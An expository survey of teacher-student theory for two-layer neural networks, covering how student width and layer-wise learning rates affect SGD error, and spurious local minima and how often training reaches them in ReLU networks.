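In 2019, Goldt, Advani and colleagues, in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, calculated the effect of student width on the remaining error. They used one new Gaussian input per step, label noise of variance σ² and a learning rate of η/d, with d very large. When they trained only the first layer and used a sigmoidal activation, the final error for small η was

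```
(σ² η / 2π) · ( m − k + k/√3 )
```

Each surplus student neuron adds to the error because it has no teacher neuron to match but still picks up label noise. With four teacher neurons, a student with 14 neurons has about 5.3 times the error of a student with four. Lowering the learning rate η to 1/m did not fully remove the effect, and the error still rose with width before levelling off.

For m linear student neurons, the final error is ησ²m/(4 − 2ηm), which becomes infinite at m = 2/η, or 40 neurons when η = 0.05. All the student neurons again make the same correction, so a learning rate that works for a narrow network can make a wide one unstable. Goldt and colleagues had no formula for ReLUs, but found in experiments that the error also grew in proportion to η and to the number of surplus student neurons.

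When both layers were trained, the error with sigmoidal neurons instead fell as the student network got wider, and for one teacher it was proportional to 1/m. Several student neurons matched the same teacher neuron, and their fan-out weights added up to the teacher neuron's, so the network averaged several noisy estimates of one neuron. With ReLU and linear neurons, the error stayed roughly constant as the width increased. Goldt and colleagues suggest this is because the student neurons did not specialise in individual teacher neurons, which the averaging requires.

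### Different rates for the two layers

The ratio between the two layers' learning rates can also determine what a network learns. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a student network that already knows all teachers but one. There are k orthonormal ReLU teachers and k students, which start at

```
w_i = v_i      for i = 1, …, k − 1
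w_k = s u      u a random unit vector, s very small
```

The output layer trains infinitely faster than the hidden layer, so the fan-out weights a_i always have their best values for the current directions, and the gradient with respect to each a_i is zero. For a ReLU, this makes the gradient with respect to w_i perpendicular to w_i, so gradient flow keeps the length of each w_i constant without a projection.

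A short student now turns much faster than a long one. As in Wang's example with one designated student, the turning speed is proportional to a_i/‖w_i‖. For students making the same contribution, a_i is itself proportional to 1/‖w_i‖. The speed therefore grows like 1/‖w_i‖², and a student of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1. As s goes to zero, the new student can finish learning before the others have moved.

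The known students' fan-out weights do change in the meantime. With 20 known teachers, and before the new student contributes anything, the best fan-out weight for each known student is 1 + 1/(19 + π) ≈ 1.045 rather than 1, because the known students together partly make up for the missing teacher. Their weights return to 1 as the new student takes over.

In this limit, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the new student recovers the last teacher from a fixed training set of n Gaussian inputs. For large enough k, the theorem requires

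```
samples:            n  ≥  C ( d + ln(1/δ) )
input dimension:    d  ≥  C k² ln(1/δ)
```

where C is a constant and δ is the failure probability. After an initial period of order k, the cosine between the new student and its teacher approaches 1 exponentially fast. The initial period is long because the new student's contribution starts at only order 1/k. The number of samples does not depend on k, whereas learning all k teachers from scratch takes at least order kd samples by any method.

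The condition on d makes a suitable random start likely. The training dynamics have spurious local minima, and the new student avoids them if it starts nearly perpendicular to the known teachers and does not point too far away from the missing one. A random direction is likely to meet both requirements only when d is large compared with k².

Boursier and Flammarion ran experiments with 20 known teachers, one new teacher, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 samples. The teachers had random weights, so they were not exactly orthogonal. Learning all 21 from scratch would mean fitting 10,500 hidden weights, and a randomly initialised network reached almost zero training loss but had a large test loss. With learning rates of 10⁻² for the output layer and 10⁻⁵ for the hidden layer, the network found the new teacher and barely changed the known students. With the same learning rate for both layers, the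 training loss also went almost to zero, but the known students moved and the test loss was much higher. Moving them roughly 4 degrees from their original directions (a cosine of about 0.997) was enough to harm the predictions.

With the slower hidden layer, training took more passes through the data to reach its best test loss. Results were similar when 80 short students started alongside the 20 known ones. Extra students might also relax the condition on d, since only one of them has to start in a good direction, but Boursier and Flammarion have not proved this.

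## Where gradient descent ends somewhere else

A small learning rate keeps gradient descent close to gradient flow, but gradient flow can end at a spurious local minimum. If the loss curves upwards in every direction around such a minimum, gradient flow converges to it from every start in some region around it. A random start then fails with positive probability, so recovery cannot be proved for every start. How often training fails depends on the teacher neurons and on the number of student neurons.

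### A minimum with one teacher missing

Safran and Shamir proved that spurious local minima exist with k orthonormal teacher neurons, for every k from 6 to 20 and any input dimension d of at least k. The inputs are Gaussian, and the student has k neurons with fan-out weights of 1. The result also holds for random Gaussian teachers, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows, because such teachers are nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths. With fewer than six teachers, gradient descent always seemed to reach zero loss.

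The smallest example has six teachers and six students:

```
five students:   0.99 along their own teacher,  0.31 along v_1,
                 −0.05 along each of the other four teachers
one student:    −0.60 along v_1,  0.22 along each of the other five teachers
```

The five students are each 18 degrees from their own teacher. The sixth student is 140 degrees from v_1, the teacher that no student matches. The loss is 0.025, compared with 3.9 for a student network that always outputs zero. The mean squared error is about 2.5% of the variance of the labels. A student network can therefore predict well without recovering every teacher.

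The gradient formula shows why the sixth student does not turn toward v_1. At 140 degrees its gating overlap with v_1 is small, so v_1 pulls it with a strength of only 0.11. Each of the other five students has a component of 0.31 along v_1. These components compensate for the lack of a student matching v_1, but they also push the sixth student away from v_1 with a combined strength of 0.38. The term that shortens the sixth student balances the net push of 0.27.

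### How a computer can prove that a minimum exists

Gradient descent stops at a point where the gradient is tiny but not exactly zero, so the existence of a minimum nearby needs a proof. Let ε be an upper bound on the gradient's length at that point, λ the smallest curvature of the loss there, and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. At distance t from the point, in any direction,

```
loss at distance t  ≥  loss at the point  +  t ( λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε )
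```

If ε is small enough, the bracket is positive at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the lowest point in the ball lies in the ball's interior and is a local minimum. The loss cannot change enough within the ball to reach zero, so the minimum is spurious.

Safran and Shamir checked these inequalities with arithmetic of guaranteed precision, since ordinary rounding errors would have invalidated the proof. In the six-teacher example, λ is at least 0.0047 and r is about 10⁻⁷.

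### How often training ends there

For each combination of widths up to 20, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts with a learning rate of 0.1. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum.

| Teachers | Exact width | One extra student | Two extra students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
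| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | Not tested |

One extra student neuron greatly lowers the failure rate, but the rate still rises quickly with the number of teacher neurons. Safran and Shamir conjectured that spurious minima might disappear if the student is sufficiently wider than the teacher.

### What an extra student changes

The function V(u) from the mean-field analysis gives the change in loss per unit of contribution added in direction u. Wherever training stops at a positive loss, V is negative in the direction of at least one teacher neuron. A student neuron added with zero weights can therefore lower the loss by growing in that direction, so every spurious minimum stops being a minimum once we add such a neuron.

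But a wider network also has arrangements in which the extra student already contributes. The simplest comes from splitting one student into two copies that share its contribution. The output stays the same, and the gradient doesn't turn either copy. If the copies turn apart by equal and opposite amounts, the loss changes in proportion to the curvature of V at their direction, plus a smaller, third-order term from the change in the output. Splitting therefore allows the loss to decrease if V curves downwards in some sideways direction, but not if V curves upwards in all of them.

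From the second derivatives in Safran and Shamir's paper, we can calculate the average curvature of V over all directions sideways to student w_i. It has the same sign as

```
S_i  =  Σ_j≠i ‖w_j‖ sin φ_ij  −  Σ_l ‖v_l‖ sin θ_il
```

which also appears in the coefficient c_i of the closed-form gradient. In the six-teacher example, S is −0.24 for the reversed student and −0.32 for each of the other five, so splitting any of the six opens a way down. According to *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir proved that neuron splitting can turn spurious minima into saddles in this way, provided the students' lengths are bounded.

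However, a path that lowers the loss need not reach zero loss. In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2022) used the symmetry of orthonormal teacher neurons to follow families of minima as the number of teacher neurons grows. When the student and teacher have the same number of neurons, the family that includes the six-neuron example exists for six or more teacher neurons. With one extra student neuron, it still exists for eight or more teacher neurons, and with two extra, it disappears.

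Safran and Shamir found a non-global minimum that remains even though the student has nine neurons and the teacher has eight. Seven student neurons each lie close to a different teacher neuron, while the other two point away from the eighth teacher neuron, in directions 40 degrees apart. The loss is 0.021, about the same as at the minima they found for a student with eight neurons.

In another of Arjevani and Field's families, every student has the same relation to the teachers, up to relabelling. One extra student turns these minima into saddles, but only just. As the number of teachers grows, the negative curvature approaches

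```
1/4 − (1 + √5)/(4π)  ≈  −0.0075
```

At that curvature, a small displacement takes about 130 units of time to grow by a factor of e, so gradient flow could stay near the saddle for a long time. Arjevani and Field also found that less symmetric minima need more extra student neurons before they become saddles.

### Families with more reversed students

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* classifies the minima for orthonormal teachers by the number of reversed students, those that point away from the teacher they are paired with. The paper assumes that all reversed students have the same length and the same inner products with the other neurons. It makes the same assumption about the aligned students. At exact width, these assumptions reduce the zero-gradient condition to 11 equations, however many teachers there are. The equations predict a separate loss level for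 each number of reversed students, and the final losses of 10,000 simulated runs cluster around these levels.

With 17 teachers, the runs ended as follows:

| Reversed students | 17 students | 18 students | 19 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The table stops at four reversed students, so its columns need not add up to 100%. A separate comparison of training methods in the same paper gives a success rate of only 77.5% for gradient descent with 19 students. The 99.6% success rate, with 36 of 10,000 runs ending at spurious minima, is closer to the result of Safran and Shamir, who saw no failures in 1,000 runs at these widths. With a failure rate of 0.36%, there is only about a 3% chance of no failures in 1,000 runs, so chance alone probably doesn't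 explain the difference.

The extra student removes the failures with one reversed student, but many runs still end at minima with three or four reversed students. The paper describes these minima as new arrangements that cannot be obtained by adding an idle student to a minimum of the narrower network.

The paper also concludes that minima with one reversed student disappear when there is one extra student, because it found no stable solutions of this kind and no run ended at one. This seems to conflict with the family that Arjevani and Field follow, which persists for eight or more teachers. One possible explanation is that training rarely reaches these minima, since Safran and Shamir reached theirs, with eight teachers and nine students, in only one of 1,000 runs. The two papers may also count reversed students differently, since two students point away from the same teacher in Safran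 and Shamir's example.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* also tested the stability of spurious minima by adding small random perturbations to the weights. At exact width, the student neurons returned to the minimum. When the network had an extra, initially inactive student neuron, the perturbation activated it and the network moved away from the minimum. This agrees with the argument about V, which shows that a student neuron starting at zero always has a direction that lowers the loss.

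### Three teachers for which no width is enough

In October 2026, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that extra width does not always remove spurious minima. Their teacher network has three neurons, whose weight vectors have length 1 and lie in the plane at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For every student width of three or more, the loss has a spurious local minimum with positive fan-out weights. Safran and Shamir's conjecture therefore fails for this teacher, though it could still hold for orthonormal teachers.

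With three students, the minimum is at the following directions and contributions. The last column gives S_i, calculated from the published weights.

| Student's direction | Contribution | Position relative to the teachers | S_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320° | 1.00 | 40° from the first teacher | −0.15 |
| 190° | 1.39 | Between the second and third teachers | −0.32 |
| 65° | 0.60 | Almost opposite the third teacher | +0.11 |

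The loss is about 0.004, or 0.4% of the loss of a network that always outputs zero. The loss cannot be zero because the teacher neuron at 0 degrees creates a kink along its boundary, and no student neuron has the same boundary.

In the plane, a student has only one sideways direction, so the sign of S_i determines whether splitting it lets the loss decrease. Splitting the student at 320 or 190 degrees does. At 65 degrees, V curves upwards, so splitting that student leaves the network at a local minimum, however many copies we make.

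The proof for the student at 65 degrees starts with copies that have moved slightly apart, while the other students may have moved slightly too. It replaces the copies with one student that has their total contribution and average direction. This merged network has three students and is close to the original minimum, so its loss is at least as high as at that minimum. Because V curves upwards here, spreading the copies around their average direction cannot lower the loss below that of the merged network, so the loss with the copies is also at least as high as at the minimum. With two or more copies the minimum is flat, because moving contribution from one copy to another doesn't change the output.

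This bad minimum is compatible with the mean-field result, in which an infinitely wide network reaches the lowest loss if its training converges. At the minimum, V is negative at 240 degrees, the direction of the third teacher, so a student there would grow even if it started with a tiny contribution. The minimum exists at every width because all the extra students are at 65 degrees and none is near 240. A wide network with random starting directions almost certainly has some students near 240 degrees. We therefore expect training to reach this minimum less often as the width grows, but the theorem gives no probabilities.

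Zimmermann and colleagues also show that, in two or more dimensions, every student that contributes at a local minimum with non-negative fan-out weights lies in the subspace spanned by the teachers. In two dimensions, they show that students with positive fan-out weights can point in at most 2k different directions when the gradient is zero, however many students there are. At a spurious minimum, the contributing students therefore usually lie in the right subspace but don't match every teacher.

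### A linear term removes the planar minima

The same paper proves a positive result for student networks with a trainable linear term β·x (a linear skip connection). If the teachers lie in a plane and have positive fan-out weights, and the student network is at least as wide as the teacher network, then every local minimum with non-negative student fan-out weights has zero loss. The result covers the three teachers above.

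The counterexample suggests why the linear term helps. At the bad minimum, the sum of the students is within 0.03 of the sum of the teachers. Turning a student towards the missing teacher would change this sum, and the ReLU loss penalises any mismatch. With a linear term, β can cancel the mismatch, so only the loss of the absolute-value parts remains.

For absolute-value neurons, only the line along which a neuron points matters. Suppose that training is stuck at a spurious minimum with all students contributing, and consider the students' lines in order of angle. The proof then has three steps:

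1. V is zero and has zero slope at every student's line. A differential equation for V implies that there must be a teacher's line between any two neighbouring students' lines, and that V is negative between them.
2. V therefore curves downwards at every student's line. If two students shared a line, they could lower the loss by turning apart, so each student has a line of its own.
3. There are then at least as many teachers as students, so a spurious minimum is impossible when m is greater than k.

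At exact width, this argument does not rule out students and teachers that alternate. Zimmermann and colleagues construct an explicit direction in which the loss curves downwards for that case. The calculation that verifies it is long, and they could not find a readable version.

Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verifies this calculation and all the paper's other results. The Lean proofs also cover the counterexample, using exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Zimmermann and colleagues used generative AI extensively to find the proofs.

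The theorem describes the loss landscape and does not prove that gradient descent converges. With the linear term, zero loss determines only the teachers' lines, as in Zhou and Ge's theorem. The theorem does not cover the six orthonormal teachers, because they do not lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds without the planar assumption, but their proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious counterpart in higher dimensions.

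A weaker version holds for finite training sets. If the inputs represent the Gaussian distribution accurately enough, any student whose training loss is the lowest within a fixed distance of its weights has zero training loss. A minimum that is lowest only within a smaller distance may still be spurious.

### Which teachers are hard to learn

Random starts fail much more often for some teachers than for others. Sandbrink and colleagues measured this in September 2026 using students exactly as wide as the teacher, with 50 random starts per teacher. Unlike in most of the proofs, the networks have biases, both layers are trained, and the training data is a fixed set of 10,000 Gaussian inputs. They counted a run as a success if the loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸.

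The experiments compared three kinds of teacher network. In the first, the neurons point in directions as different as possible, and half have negative fan-out weights. The second has random weights and no biases. In the third, all neurons lie within 22.5 degrees of a common direction and have fan-out weights of 1. The table gives the success rates for ReLU networks, each based on 1,500 runs.

| Teachers and input dimension | Spread-out teachers | Random teachers | Similar teachers |
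|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teachers, d = 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 teachers, d = 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 teachers, d = 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 teachers, d = 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |

Students recover spread-out teachers most often, and the advantage grows with the number of teachers. But the spread-out teachers also had mixed signs, unlike the similar ones, and high success rates needed both different directions and mixed signs. When Sandbrink and colleagues gave spread-out teachers equal signs, or similar teachers mixed signs, the success rate was only slightly above that of the original similar teachers.

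How the students fail also depends on the teachers' signs. When the teachers have the same sign, a student's boundary often moves outside the data, leaving the student either inactive on every input or active on every input and therefore linear. When the signs are mixed, failed runs more often end at minima where all boundaries still cross the data.

The results for two teachers depend on the assumptions. With infinite Gaussian data, no biases and an output layer that adjusts instantly, Sandbrink and colleagues found no spurious minima for teachers of equal sign at any angle they tested. For teachers of opposite sign, both students could align with the same teacher and leave the other unmatched. With finite data and ordinary training, teachers of equal sign were slightly harder to learn than teachers of opposite sign, because many students' boundaries moved outside the data.

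Starting close to the teachers helps, but it does not predict every outcome. For each run, Sandbrink and colleagues measured how well the students' starting directions and signs matched the teachers'. The match predicted better than chance which runs would succeed and which would lose a boundary outside the data, but not which would end at the other spurious minima.

Training the output layer faster and the biases more slowly raised the success rate for all three kinds of teacher, because fewer boundaries left the data. These learning rates probably give a student with the wrong sign time to correct it. In experiments with one teacher and one student, no student that started with the wrong sign recovered the teacher under ordinary training, whatever its starting angle.
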